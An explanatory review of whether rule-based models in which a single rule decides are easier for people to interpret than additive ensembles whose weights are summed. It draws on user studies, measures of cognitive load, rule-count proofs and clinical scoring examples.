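# Are single decisive rules easier for people to interpret than rules whose evidence adds up?

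## Two ways of combining rules, and what counts as easy to interpret

An interpretable model is a predictive model that a person can read and work through without a second program to explain it. Many such models consist of rules. Here, a rule is an if-then statement whose condition, such as "oxygen saturation below 90 per cent", is either true or false for a given case. The rule fires when its condition is true. Researchers learn such rules from records of loans, diagnoses and bail decisions, often to answer a yes-or-no question. A model with several rules must also have a way to combine them.

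In some models a single rule that fires decides the answer, while in others the total weight of all the rules that fire decides it. The first kind is often said to be easier for people to interpret because it puts less load on working memory, the small store of information a person can hold and manipulate during a task. A reader can stop at the first decisive rule that fires, but with weighted rules has to find all that fire and keep a running total of their weights.

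Papers differ in how strongly they claim that single decisive rules are easier to interpret. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, writes that the number of rules that fire together "determines the cognitive load of tracing any prediction". In weighted models that RuleFit, a standard method, produced from five datasets, an average of 6.7 to 19.2 rules fired per case, depending on the dataset. But the paper's evidence consists of counts, and Krishnamoorthy concedes that user studies would be needed to show how a model's structure affects the people who review it. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, write only that the interpretability of weighted rules is "not comparable to rule sets", which could mean that it is worse or that no common scale exists. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021)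 cites a user study for the statement that unordered decisive rules take less effort than decision trees and decision lists, two forms described below. That study, from 2016, compared them with decision lists but included no trees or weighted rules.

### The two forms

A sufficient rule is one that settles the prediction whenever it fires, whatever the other rules say. A sufficient rule set is an unordered set of such rules, with a default answer for cases in which none fires. Write qᵢ(x) for the result of applying rule i to case x, with 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it does not. A set of k rules with "no" as its default then works like this:

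> **yes** if q₁(x) = 1 or q₂(x) = 1 or … or qₖ(x) = 1; otherwise **no**

Papers also call this a rule set, a decision set or an OR of ANDs, the last because each condition is usually a string of tests joined by "and". In a two-rule example from Dash and colleagues, risk is high if a person either has fewer than five accounts, or has seven or more accounts and a debt above $1,000.

An additive rule ensemble gives each rule a weight wᵢ, positive or negative, and adds a constant b:

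> **yes** if b + w₁q₁(x) + w₂q₂(x) + … + wₖqₖ(x) > 0; otherwise **no**

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built models as weighted sums of simple rules in this way, and later authors start from their formulation. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, helpfully describe the constant as the weight of a "default rule" that every case satisfies. Often the total is useful for more than its sign, because a logistic curve turns it into a probability. A yes from a sufficient rule set comes with no such probability. Linear and logistic regression are also weighted-sum models, but they put weights on the variables themselves.

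Suppose a clinic wants a model that advises whether to refer a patient to hospital. (The example is invented, and nobody should use it on a patient.) The sufficient rule set says "refer" if any of these is true:

- the patient has a fever of 39 °C or more and a stiff neck
- oxygen saturation is below 90 per cent
- the patient is over 70 and confused

The additive rule ensemble starts from b = −2.0 and has five rules:

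| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fever of 39 °C or more | +1.2 |
| Stiff neck | +1.5 |
| Oxygen saturation below 90 per cent | +2.5 |
| Over 70 and confused | +2.2 |
| Improving for 24 hours | −0.9 |

The two models give different answers for a patient who has a fever and a stiff neck but has been improving for 24 hours. In the sufficient set, the first rule fires and the answer is to refer, whatever else is true of the patient. In the ensemble, the score is −2.0 + 1.2 + 1.5 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the answer is not to refer. Without the improvement, the score would be +0.7 and the answer from both models would be to refer.

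They agree on every patient who is not improving. Low oxygen is enough by itself (+0.5), and so is confusion in someone over 70 (+0.2). Fever alone is not enough (−0.8), nor is a stiff neck alone (−0.5), but the two together are. For these patients, the weights are a roundabout way of writing the three sufficient rules. The difference comes from the fifth rule, which means that an improving patient needs low oxygen or confusion when over 70, plus at least one other finding from the first four rows. Writing the whole ensemble as sufficient rules takes eight rules, and the number can grow exponentially as ensembles get larger.

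When the sufficient set refers a patient, the reason fits on one line, but when it sends a patient home, the only explanation is that all three rules failed. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) makes the general point that short explanations are fairly easy to extract for an answer that has its own rules, but not for one that has none. This asymmetry also matters for the claim about memory, because the reader can stop early only when the answer is yes. To reach a "no", the reader must go through every rule, just as with a sum, and saves only the arithmetic.

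Some published decision sets are also less decisive than the definition suggests. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) allows rules for several different answers, such as lung cancer, depression and diabetes. When two rules with different answers fire on the same patient, a tie-breaking function picks the one that did best on the training data. A rule can therefore fire without deciding the answer, so it is not strictly sufficient. Across the paper's datasets, either the tie-breaker or the default supplied the answer in 14 to 22 per cent of cases.

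### When a rule inside a sum decides alone

A rule in an additive ensemble can be sufficient as well, and there is a simple test for it. Assume the worst case for rule i, in which no other positive rule fires and every negative rule that could fire does. Rule i is sufficient for "yes" if the total still comes out above zero:

> b + wᵢ + (all negative weights that can fire together with rule i) > 0

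No rule in this ensemble settles a referral by itself. The oxygen rule, the heaviest in the example, falls short at 2.5 − 2.0 − 0.9 = −0.4. Confusion over 70 also falls short, at −0.7, and fever and stiff neck fall short even before the deduction.

The test counts only rules that can fire together. If the ensemble had a negative weight for oxygen of 98 per cent or more, the test would leave that rule out, because it could never fire for the same patient as the low-oxygen rule. The test can also be too strict, because it ignores positive rules that always fire alongside rule i. For example, a positive rule for oxygen below 94 per cent would fire whenever the below-90 rule did, so its weight would always add to the total. The exact condition is that the total is above zero in every possible case where rule i fires.

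By this test, a published model that adds up weights can still contain rules that settle the prediction alone. *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (Kanamori, 2023) includes an eight-rule ensemble that RuleFit produced from the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records on people's work and income. The ensemble starts from a constant of zero, adds the weights of the rules that fire, and predicts an income below $50,000 if the total is above zero. The three negative weights sum to −0.232. The four largest positive weights are 1.006, 0.644, 0.411 and 0.312, so any one of these four rules is sufficient for that prediction, even if all three negative rules fire. A reader who knew this could stop at the first of the four that fires, but it isn't stated on the page. Kanamori's own method trains the ensemble so that few rules fire on any one case. On these data it reduced the average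 from 3.8 to 1.1, which seldom leaves much to add up.

*Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2025) includes an additive ensemble in which each rule is decisive. The ensemble, which sorts banknotes, starts at +1.46 and has two rules, with weights of −4.58 and −12.7. Either rule takes the total below zero, so either is sufficient for a "no", and the answer is "yes" if neither fires. The paper also shows a rule set that another method learned from the same data, with three rules, one of which is redundant because it fires only where the others already do. The additive ensemble is the shorter model here, and readers need to add its weights only if they want the probability, which depends on the size of the total.

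The particular numbers in a sum determine whether a reader has to weigh pieces of evidence against each other. An experiment that compares "rules" with "weights" may therefore be testing a smaller difference than those labels suggest.

### Lists and trees

Decision lists and decision trees fall between these two ways of combining rules. A decision list is a series of rules in a fixed order (if, else if, else), and the first rule that fires decides. A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which one path leads to the answer. Neither involves adding up evidence, but a rule in the middle of a list can't be read on its own, because it applies only when no earlier rule has fired.

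Lakkaraju and colleagues give a medical example. The third rule in their list assigns diabetes to patients aged 60 or over whose body-mass index is above a certain level, but it applies only to patients who matched neither of the first two rules. Its full condition therefore also requires that the patient is not a smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and is not at risk of depression. In the referral example, if a list opened with "if improving for 24 hours, do not refer", every later rule would apply only to patients who had not been improving for 24 hours. Only the first rule in a list is sufficient as written, because the condition for each later rule must also state that the earlier conditions were not met.

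In a tree, the last question on a branch means little without the questions above it, but the whole path from top to bottom is a sufficient rule, and exactly one path fits each case. According to Behzadimanesh and colleagues (2026), this limits trees, because a small number of simple rules can produce complicated behaviour only by overlapping, and paths in a tree cannot overlap. In both lists and trees, then, a single rule decides each case, as in sufficient sets, but no line can be read in isolation, which is also true of sums.

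### What people do in the studies

"Easy" has to mean easy for some purpose, and the studies use four main tasks.

The most common test is forward simulation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines this as giving a person an explanation and an input and asking them to work out the model's output, regardless of the true answer. If people can do this, the model is simulatable. In the example, they would get the table of weights and a patient's details and work out whether the model's output is to refer the patient. When the rules only approximate a more complex system, researchers must also choose whether to count the system's own prediction or the explanation's as correct. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) allows for both. If the model consists of its rules, the two predictions are the same.

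Checking a given answer is a slightly different task, which Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) call verification in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants see the rules, the facts of the case and a recommendation, and say whether the recommendation follows from the rules and facts. A sufficient set should make a correct "yes" easy to check, since one firing rule proves it.

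Counterfactual simulation comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. Lage and colleagues name a change and ask whether it makes a difference, as do Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, who call these "what if" questions. For the improving patient with a score of −0.2, "What if the improvement stopped?" needs one step, −0.2 + 0.9 = +0.7. "What would get this patient referred?" needs a search and has several right answers. Sufficient sets can also be awkward, because moving a patient from yes to no requires switching off every rule that fires. A patient of 75 with confusion and low oxygen therefore needs at least two changes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues let participants alter only one attribute, so a participant under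 that restriction could not succeed with this patient.

Finally, people can be asked to describe a class in words. Lakkaraju and colleagues had participants write down what characterises the cases that receive a given label. For a sufficient set, the list of rules is already such a description. For a sum, the writer has to work out which combinations cross zero. In the referral example, that means finding something equivalent to the eight rules.

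Researchers disagree about whether success at any of these tasks amounts to understanding. Slack and colleagues treat their two tasks as a lower bound, so failure counts against a model more than success counts for it.

### How researchers measure load

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. Researchers have to infer it, usually from time, errors, people's own reports or performance on a second task. In *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 experiments on software interfaces and found that performance measures, which include time and errors, were used most often.

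Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. Darejeh and colleagues point out that experience, motivation and fatigue all affect it, and that a long delay can come from boredom as well as from overload. When a study compares model forms, response time also includes the time spent reading them. Five weighted rules contain more text than three sufficient ones, so a slower answer need not mean that people struggled to remember anything.

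Errors show mental load only when it is high enough to cause mistakes. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing a loan model and a fraud model, and between 92 and 100 per cent of answers were correct for all four. Participants still rated the three simplified forms as easier than the original equation, a difference that was not evident from the errors.

Self-report picks up such differences. Lage and colleagues asked participants for a rating from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard) after each question, before they learned whether they had been right. Longer questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index include separate questions about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. But people give these ratings from memory, and they may misjudge their own effort or say what they think is expected. A rating also doesn't show what made the task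 hard, which might have been holding a running total, a dislike of decimals or small print.

Giving people a second task comes closest to testing the claim about working memory. Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021), in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*, distinguishes two uses of a second task. Experimenters can assess load by measuring how performance on the second task drops while people do the main one, or they can induce load by using the second task to take up mental resources and measuring how performance on the main task drops. One direct test would be to induce load by having people keep a string of digits in mind while they apply each kind of model. If sums are harder because of working memory, remembering the digits should reduce performance on sums more than on sufficient sets. However, the second task can disrupt the main one for reasons unrelated to memory. Esmaeili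 Bijarsari also found that most experimenters invent a new second task for each study and rarely validate it, so results are hard to compare. A poorly chosen task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, might not use the mental capacity that adding up requires.

Papers that propose new models mostly skip all four and count a model's parts instead. Dash and colleagues add one point for each rule and one for each condition in it. The referral set scores 8 and the ensemble 11, but this count leaves out the ensemble's six numbers and the work of adding them. Behzadimanesh and colleagues (2026), whose own measure is related to this one, say that it mainly captures the memory needed to store a model and does not reflect how much harder mental arithmetic is than comparing a value with a threshold.

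## The case for rules that each decide alone

People who favour sufficient rules argue that they take less work to use. A reader can understand each rule without looking at the others. To apply the model, the reader goes through the rules until one fires, without keeping a running total. The rule that fired is also the reason for the answer, so anyone who doubts the answer knows what to check. Much of this argument was first made as a criticism of decision lists, and the part about independence needs adapting before it applies to weighted rules.

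### Reading one rule at a time

Lakkaraju and colleagues argue for decision sets, in which each rule "can assign its label without regard for any other rules". No "else" connects the rules, so each one has to predict well on its own, and people can learn them one at a time. In a decision list, a rule applies only when none of the rules above it do, so lower rules cover narrower and narrower groups, and readers can reach some diagnoses only by ruling out the others.

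They measure this burden by counting, for each rule in a list, its own conditions plus those of every rule above it. On their medical data, rules averaged 3.17 conditions in a decision set of 12 rules and 8.46 in a decision list of 11. But this measure assumes what it is meant to show, that the earlier rules make each later one harder to read. A reader who applies the list to one patient has already rejected the earlier rules on reaching a later one, and needn't work through them again. Checking that the earlier rules don't apply becomes a burden when someone reads a later rule on its own, for example to find out which patients the model labels as diabetic.

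Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, call a rule "self-standing" if its own condition determines whether it applies. By that standard, a weighted rule is self-standing too. It fires whenever its condition is true and adds the same weight whatever else fires, and the order of the rows makes no difference. But its effect on the answer depends on the other rules, so a reader can't tell from its row alone whether it will change the answer. In the referral example, a stiff neck adds 1.5. For a patient with a fever, that takes the score from −0.8 to +0.7 and changes the answer. For a patient with no other findings, it takes the score from −2.0 to −0.5, and the answer stays the same. The answer also stays the same for a patient with low oxygen, whose score is already positive.

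*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper that dates from 1986, contains an older and deeper version of this objection. Rules are syntactically modular if a person can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and semantically modular if doing so leaves the others as valid as they were. "If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" is modular in both senses, because no further rule can weaken it. Rules with numbers attached are usually only syntactically modular.

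Their example is a person holding one of two urns, each equally likely at the start. The first urn contains one white ball and two black, and the second contains two white and one black. The person draws balls without putting them back. Two black draws prove that it is the first urn. But if the first draw is white, a black ball on the second draw only raises the probability of the first urn from a third to a half. So no single weight for "the second ball is black" is right in both situations.

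The same difficulty affects additive rule ensembles, because the learning method usually fits the weights together. The +1.5 for a stiff neck is a good weight alongside the other four rules, but might be a poor one without the fever row. A sufficient rule can be read alone and keeps its meaning through such edits, because the model ignores everything else about the patient once the rule fires. It doesn't necessarily keep its accuracy, though. Rules learned from patient records can have exceptions, and "fever and stiff neck, so refer" may be bad advice for a patient who is improving.

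### Counting the checks

When each rule is sufficient on its own, a reader can stop at the first one that fires. Suppose a set has six such rules, exactly one fires, and it is equally likely to be in any position. The reader checks (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5 rules on average, while a reader of a six-rule sum normally checks all six. More generally, if m of k rules fire and their positions are random, the reader reaches the first one that fires after (k + 1)/(m + 1) checks on average.

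| Rules that fire, out of six | Average checks, sufficient set | Checks, sum | Weights to add, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 6 | 3 |

As more rules fire, the sufficient set takes less work and the sum takes more. But when no rule fires, both readers check all six, so the sufficient set saves checks only on "yes" cases. In screening, most answers may be "no". If one case in ten is a "yes", with one rule firing, the sufficient set averages 5.75 checks per case, barely fewer than six.

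The table also assumes that both models have the same number of rules. Rewriting the five-rule referral ensemble in sufficient form takes eight rules, so sending a patient home would require eight checks instead of five.

Decision lists also allow early stopping, so it is an advantage only over sums. Unlike a list, a sufficient set lets the reader check the rules in any order. A nurse could start with the oxygen reading because it takes a few seconds, or with whichever rule fires most often, and get the same answer.

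Readers can sometimes stop adding early as well, once the remaining weights can no longer change the sign of the sum. If a patient has normal oxygen, no confusion and no stiff neck, a reader who starts with the heaviest rules has a score of −2.0 after three checks. A fever could raise it only to −0.8, so the answer must be "no" and the reader can skip the last two of the five rules. With a sufficient set, the reader must check every rule before answering "no". Stopping a sum early saves checks but adds to the load on memory, because the reader must compare the current total with all the remaining weights.

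The claim about working memory is mostly about the running total. For the patient with a fever and a stiff neck who has been improving, the score starts at −2.0, goes to −0.8 and then +0.7, stays there for two rows, and ends at −0.2. The reader has to remember a signed decimal while testing the next condition, and update it three times. Anyone who forgets the total has to start again, and anyone who stops at +0.7 gets the wrong answer. With the sufficient set, the reader has to remember only which rules are still unchecked.

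### The rule as the reason

Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2016) write in *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification* that a rule set "provides reasons for predictions". If the oxygen rule triggers a referral, a doctor can dispute the reading or the 90 per cent threshold without considering the rest of the model, unless another rule also fires.

When the evidence from rules adds up, the full reason for an answer is longer than when a single rule decides. Kanamori argues that an exact explanation of one prediction needs every rule that fires, with its weight, but none of the others. This counts only the rules in the explanation, and the reader still has to test every rule to find the ones that fire.

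The length of a reason can matter in lending. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. According to its guidance, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders may use scores, but if a score added up a dozen active rules, they would have to choose which to report. A rule that was sufficient for "reject" would already be a short reason. If "reject" were the default, there would be no such rule to cite, so this advantage depends on writing the rules for the answer that people are likely to contest.

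*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) provides a mathematical counterpart to this step. It defines a sufficient reason as a set of facts about a case that fixes the model's answer whatever the other facts are. When a sufficient rule fires, the facts it names automatically meet this definition. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of facts is a sufficient reason for a single decision tree, but for a weighted vote of many trees this check is coNP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case as the number of trees grows. This holds even if each tree is very small, and a rule can be written as a very small tree.

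The result gives limited support to the claim about human readers. Bassan and colleagues also show that the check is tractable when there are few trees, and it is easy for a single linear model, which is also a weighted sum. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for an OR of ANDs. These results describe how computing time grows with the size of the model, so they imply little about a person reading five weighted rules on a page.

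### When many weighted rules overlap

The referral ensemble is tidy because it is a made-up example. To see what learning methods actually produce, Krishnamoorthy fitted RuleFit and two other additive methods to five datasets, using one training-test split per dataset. Krishnamoorthy describes three obstacles to tracing a prediction.

A model that adds up the weights of its rules can contain pairs of nearly identical rules with opposite signs. In the RuleFit model for a dataset of crab measurements, two rules set slightly different upper limits on the same three variables, but one has a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17. Each rule applies to 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 crabs satisfy both. A reader has to add the two weights to find the net effect for those 36, which is −1.06, and would get the direction wrong from the second rule alone.

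Nested thresholds cause a different problem. The same model has seven rules on the same two variables, and they form ten pairs in which one rule's cases lie entirely or almost entirely within the other's. In one pair, the outer rule has a weight of −0.11 and the inner rule −0.87, so a crab that satisfies only the outer rule gets −0.11 and a crab that satisfies both gets −0.98. The effect of being small therefore builds up in steps, and there is no single boundary for a reader to remember. In a set of rules that each decide alone, a rule that fired only where another already did would be redundant, and the modeller could delete it.

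A reader may also have to add up many rules to understand one prediction. RuleFit's averages ranged from 6.7 to 19.2 rules per case, but one case, a crab, had 35. FIGS sums small trees, using one path from each, and the fitted models had between 1 and 18 trees. All ten SIRUS rules contribute to every prediction, because each rule has one output when its condition is true and another when it is false.

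These figures make keeping a running total look much harder than the referral example does. Few people could confidently add 35 signed decimals in their head. But Krishnamoorthy counted conditions and did not test readers. For RuleFit, the average across 12 datasets is 78.1 conditions consulted per case, practically the same as the 78 in the whole model. That count assumes a reader checks every condition every time, without taking shortcuts.

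The paper's remedy is another additive model, which builds a few trees and uses each variable in at most one of them. Every case follows one path in each tree, and the model adds the weights of those paths to some single terms. This prevents different trees from setting competing thresholds on the same variable, and reduces the average number of conditions per case to 30.0. The first two obstacles therefore come from overlapping rules, and a modeller can remove much of the overlap while keeping the weights, though the reader must still add them up.

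### What the argument predicts

Suppose one group of people works out the answers of a sufficient set and another works out those of a sum, with the same number of equally long rules in each. If the argument is right, the group with the set should be faster when the answer is "yes", and its advantage should grow with the number of rules. The advantage should be much smaller when no rule fires, because both groups then have to check every rule. As more rules fire, people should get faster with the set and slower with the sum. A difference in the amount of text could not produce this pattern, so it would be strong evidence for the argument. If the argument is right, there should also be little difference between a set and a list when people apply the model to a case, and a larger difference when they describe a class. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared sets and lists in this way in their 2016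 user study.

People should also make different errors with the two forms. With a sufficient set, a reader who overlooks the only rule that fires will answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes". If three rules fire, overlooking one doesn't change the answer. With a sum, every rule that fires gives the reader another chance to drop a weight or a minus sign, and wrong answers should be most common when the true total is close to zero.

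Having to remember digits should make it harder for people to add up weighted rules than to apply a rule that decides alone. This difference should grow as more weighted rules fire and shrink if people can write the total down. It should almost disappear with an additive ensemble like Kanamori's, in which about one rule fires per case.

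## The case for rules whose weights are added

People who favour weighted rules accept that adding takes effort but argue that it is worthwhile. A weight means the same thing for every patient. A short table of weights can replace a very long set of sufficient rules, and it shows how the model reaches a decision when the evidence conflicts. Doctors have used additive scores at the bedside for decades, with weights small enough to add easily.

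### What a weight tells the reader

Behzadimanesh and colleagues (2025) call additive rule ensembles modular. The model simply adds up its rules, so a person can interpret them one at a time. They conclude that anyone who can work through each rule can, in principle, work through the whole model. Behzadimanesh and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim but add that the model's length matters a great deal. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, also fits the additive formula but is usually far too big to be called interpretable.

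Heckerman and Horvitz used "modular" to describe what happens to the other rules when someone adds or deletes one. Here it refers to reading a finished model, and in that sense the claim has some force. In the referral ensemble, a stiff neck always adds 1.5 to the score. If a logistic curve turns the score into a probability, that multiplies the odds of "refer" (its probability divided by that of "do not refer") by about 4.5. The same factor raises the probability from 12 to 38 per cent for a patient with no other findings and from 31 to 67 per cent for a patient with a fever. A rule low in a decision list has no such constant effect.

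Even so, a rule's weight doesn't show whether it will decide the case, because the result also depends on the patient's other findings and on the constant. Suppose the clinic became more cautious and changed the constant from −2.0 to −1.0, leaving all five weights alone. A fever alone would become enough for a referral (+0.2), and so would a stiff neck alone (+0.5). Even in an improving patient, low oxygen would be enough (−1.0 + 2.5 − 0.9 = +0.6), and so would confusion in someone over 70 (+0.3).

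Even if each rule is easy to work through, the whole model may not be, because the reader also has to add up the weights, which is what people on the other side object to. The weights are also specific to one set of rules, because the method in both papers refits all of them each time it adds a rule.

Reading rules one at a time works best when they test different things. It suits the referral table, where each finding has one row, but not Krishnamoorthy's crab model, where some nearly identical rules have weights with opposite signs.

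### How many rules each form needs

Any sufficient rule set can be turned into a sum by giving every rule a weight of 1 and answering "yes" when the total is at least 1, which happens exactly when one or more rules fire. The smallest additive model for a task therefore never has more rules than the smallest sufficient set.

A set of rules whose weights are added can become much longer when rewritten as rules that are each sufficient alone. Suppose a doctor should act when a patient has at least five of ten signs. Ten rules can express this by addition, one per sign, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 5. Expressing it with sufficient rules takes 252, one for each combination of five signs.

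The answer for a patient with exactly five signs is "yes", so some rule must fire. That rule must require all five signs, because otherwise it would also fire for an otherwise identical patient who had only four of them. It therefore cannot fire for a patient with a different five signs, who lacks at least one of the signs it requires. Each group of five needs its own rule, and there are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 such groups. No more rules are necessary, because anyone with six or more signs has at least one of these groups.

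Writing rules for "no" instead, with "yes" as the default, helps only a little. A patient is a "no" when at least six of the ten signs are absent, and that takes 210 rules. Changing the threshold makes much more difference. If one sign were enough for a "yes", ten rules would do. Requiring two signs would take 45 rules, requiring three would take 120, and requiring all ten would take one.

The same reasoning produces the eight sufficient rules for the referral ensemble. The method is to look for the smallest combinations of findings that keep the score above zero whatever else is true of the patient:

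- fever and stiff neck, and not improving
- low oxygen, and not improving
- over 70 and confused, and not improving
- low oxygen and fever
- low oxygen and stiff neck
- low oxygen, and over 70 and confused
- over 70 and confused, and fever
- over 70 and confused, and stiff neck

The ensemble would need only three sufficient rules without the row for improvement. That row adds five more rules and an extra condition in each of the original three. Using Dash and colleagues' count, the eight rules score 29 and the ensemble scores 11.

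Real clinical checklists often require at least a certain number of the listed items. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a checklist that predicts a stay of more than three days in intensive care if a patient has at least three of six signs, such as a heart rate of 85 or more. Expressing this checklist as rules that are each sufficient on their own would take 20 rules with three conditions each.

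One answer from supporters of sufficient rules is that the gap is so large only because each condition is a string of tests joined by "and". If a condition could be "at least five of these ten signs", one sufficient rule would replace all 252. The rule language of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues allows conditions of this kind. However, anyone checking such a rule has to count, which is a simple kind of adding.

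The gap also applies more to the whole model than to the explanation of any one decision. If a patient has exactly five signs, the reason for "yes" is the same five signs in both forms.

Many tasks don't involve counting evidence. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) tested their method on finished games of noughts and crosses in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*. The task was to say whether X had won. There are eight ways to win, one for each line of three, and their decision list included all eight and made no mistakes. Eight rules, each sufficient on its own, describe this task completely, so weights would add nothing.

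### Equal length or equal accuracy

Anyone comparing the two forms has to decide what to keep equal. If both models have the same number of rules, readers of the sum have to add the weights, while readers of the set can sometimes stop early. But the two models may not be equally accurate. In the five-of-ten task, a set of ten sufficient rules could recognise only ten of the 252 possible patients with exactly five signs, whereas a sum of ten rules gets every patient right.

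If the models have to be equally accurate instead, the set of sufficient rules may need to be much longer, and reading the extra rules can take more effort than stopping early saves. Sufficient rules could therefore be easier to interpret than additive rules in an experiment with equal rule counts but harder in one with equal accuracy, even with the same readers. A designer with a fixed accuracy target would care more about the equal-accuracy result.

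It doesn't follow that sums are shorter in practice. Behzadimanesh and colleagues (2025) compared DRNet, a method that learns an OR of ANDs, with gradient boosting, which builds a weighted ensemble one rule at a time. For five datasets, they recorded how large a model each method needed to reach the same error rate, counting one point per rule and two per condition. These are the medians over ten runs:

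| Dataset | Sufficient rules (DRNet) | Weighted rules (boosting) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 20 | target not reached |
| Banknotes | 85 | 28 |
| Voice | 13 | 52 |
| Magic | 9 | 42 |
| Liver | 12 | 8 |

The sufficient rules were the smaller model on three of the five datasets. The proof is about the smallest model that exists, which a learning method may not find, so this result doesn't contradict it. The boosting method was limited to ten rules, and it fitted probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. The target was also DRNet's own average error rate.

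The result was very different when Behzadimanesh and colleagues set a target for log loss, which measures how good a model's probabilities are. DRNet, which gives only yes or no, missed the target on all five datasets. So "equally accurate" can mean equally good at giving correct answers or equally good at giving probabilities, and sufficient rules do well only in the first sense.

### When sufficient rules disagree

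Sufficient rules can conflict only if they give different answers, as rules for different diagnoses do. The decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues can contain such conflicts. In the thesis *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, which includes the work with van Leeuwen on unordered rules, Yang (2024) argues that most such sets have a hidden order.

In Yang's example, a model labels a patient as having flu because of a fever. If the model also has a higher-ranked rule that predicts dysentery from blood in the stool, then "fever, so flu" is an incomplete explanation, because the model would have predicted dysentery if there had been blood. A full explanation has to mention every higher-ranked rule that did not apply. The same is true of a decision list, but a list shows the order of its rules explicitly.

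Methods differ in how they handle several rules that fire on the same case. According to Yang, the decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues use the rule with the highest F1 score. This score is high when most of the cases that a rule covers have its label and the rule covers most of the cases with that label. Another method, DRS, uses the most accurate rule. The older method CN2 takes a weighted average of the probabilities from all the rules that fire, which is close to an additive model.

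Defenders of weights can say that a sum does not depend on a hidden order of rules. Every rule that fires counts, and the table shows by how much. In the referral ensemble, improvement subtracts 0.9 from the sum for referral, and a reader can see which combinations of findings outweigh it. The three-rule sufficient set can include evidence against a referral only as an extra condition in each rule, such as "not improving".

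Yang and van Leeuwen keep the rules unordered and train them so that they rarely conflict. The method estimates each rule's probabilities from all the training cases that satisfy its condition, including those that also satisfy other rules. If several rules apply to a new case, the model takes its probabilities from the proportions among all training cases that satisfy at least one of those rules.

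The method discourages conflict between rules by counting cases that satisfy only one of them when it estimates the probability for cases that satisfy both. Suppose one rule covers 100 patients, 80 of them with flu, and another covers 100 patients, 20 of them with flu. Twenty patients satisfy both rules, and 18 of those have flu. Together the rules cover 180 patients, 82 of them with flu, so the model gives anyone who satisfies both a 46 per cent chance of flu. The true figure for that group is 90 per cent. The training procedure penalises such a bad fit, so it tends to reject this pair. If 78 of the second rule's patients had flu, including 16 in the overlap, the pooled figure would be 79 per cent, close to what each rule gives by itself.

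Yang tested whether the order still mattered by picking one of the firing rules at random and using only its probabilities. Yang measured the effect on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Across 31 datasets, random picking changed AUC by less than 0.01, but for CN2 the change was usually more than 0.01, and on eight datasets it was more than 0.05.

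This is a good reply to the charge of hidden order, though a small average change doesn't guarantee that every patient gets the same answer from each rule. The default still depends on all the other rules, as Yang acknowledges. Yang in turn criticizes methods that combine votes. FURIA weights the output of every rule that fires, so it cannot give a single rule as the reason for its prediction. Readers can see how an additive ensemble resolves a disagreement between rules, but only by going through the arithmetic.

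### Scores in whole points

Much of the difficulty in adding weights comes from positive and negative decimals, which many clinical scores avoid. The CHADS₂ score, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. The total runs from 0 to 6, so people can count it on their fingers.

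The referral ensemble can also use points, with a referral at two or more:

| Rule | Original weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fever of 39 °C or more | +1.2 | 1 |
| Stiff neck | +1.5 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation below 90 per cent | +2.5 | 2 |
| Over 70 and confused | +2.2 | 2 |
| Improving for 24 hours | −0.9 | −1 |

This version gives the same answer as the original for every possible patient, though rounding won't always preserve every answer. For the improving patient with a fever and a stiff neck, the reader counts "one, two, one" instead of keeping a running total in signed decimals. Its probabilities are coarser, however. Low oxygen alone gave 62 per cent in the original and confusion over 70 alone gave 55, but both now score two points.

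Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues go further and give every item exactly one point. Their system, AgentScore, uses a language model to propose rules, tests them on patient data, and assembles a checklist of at most six. They argue that adding terms such as +5 and −3 takes more mental arithmetic and may cause errors under time pressure. Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression, so the restriction reduced accuracy only slightly.

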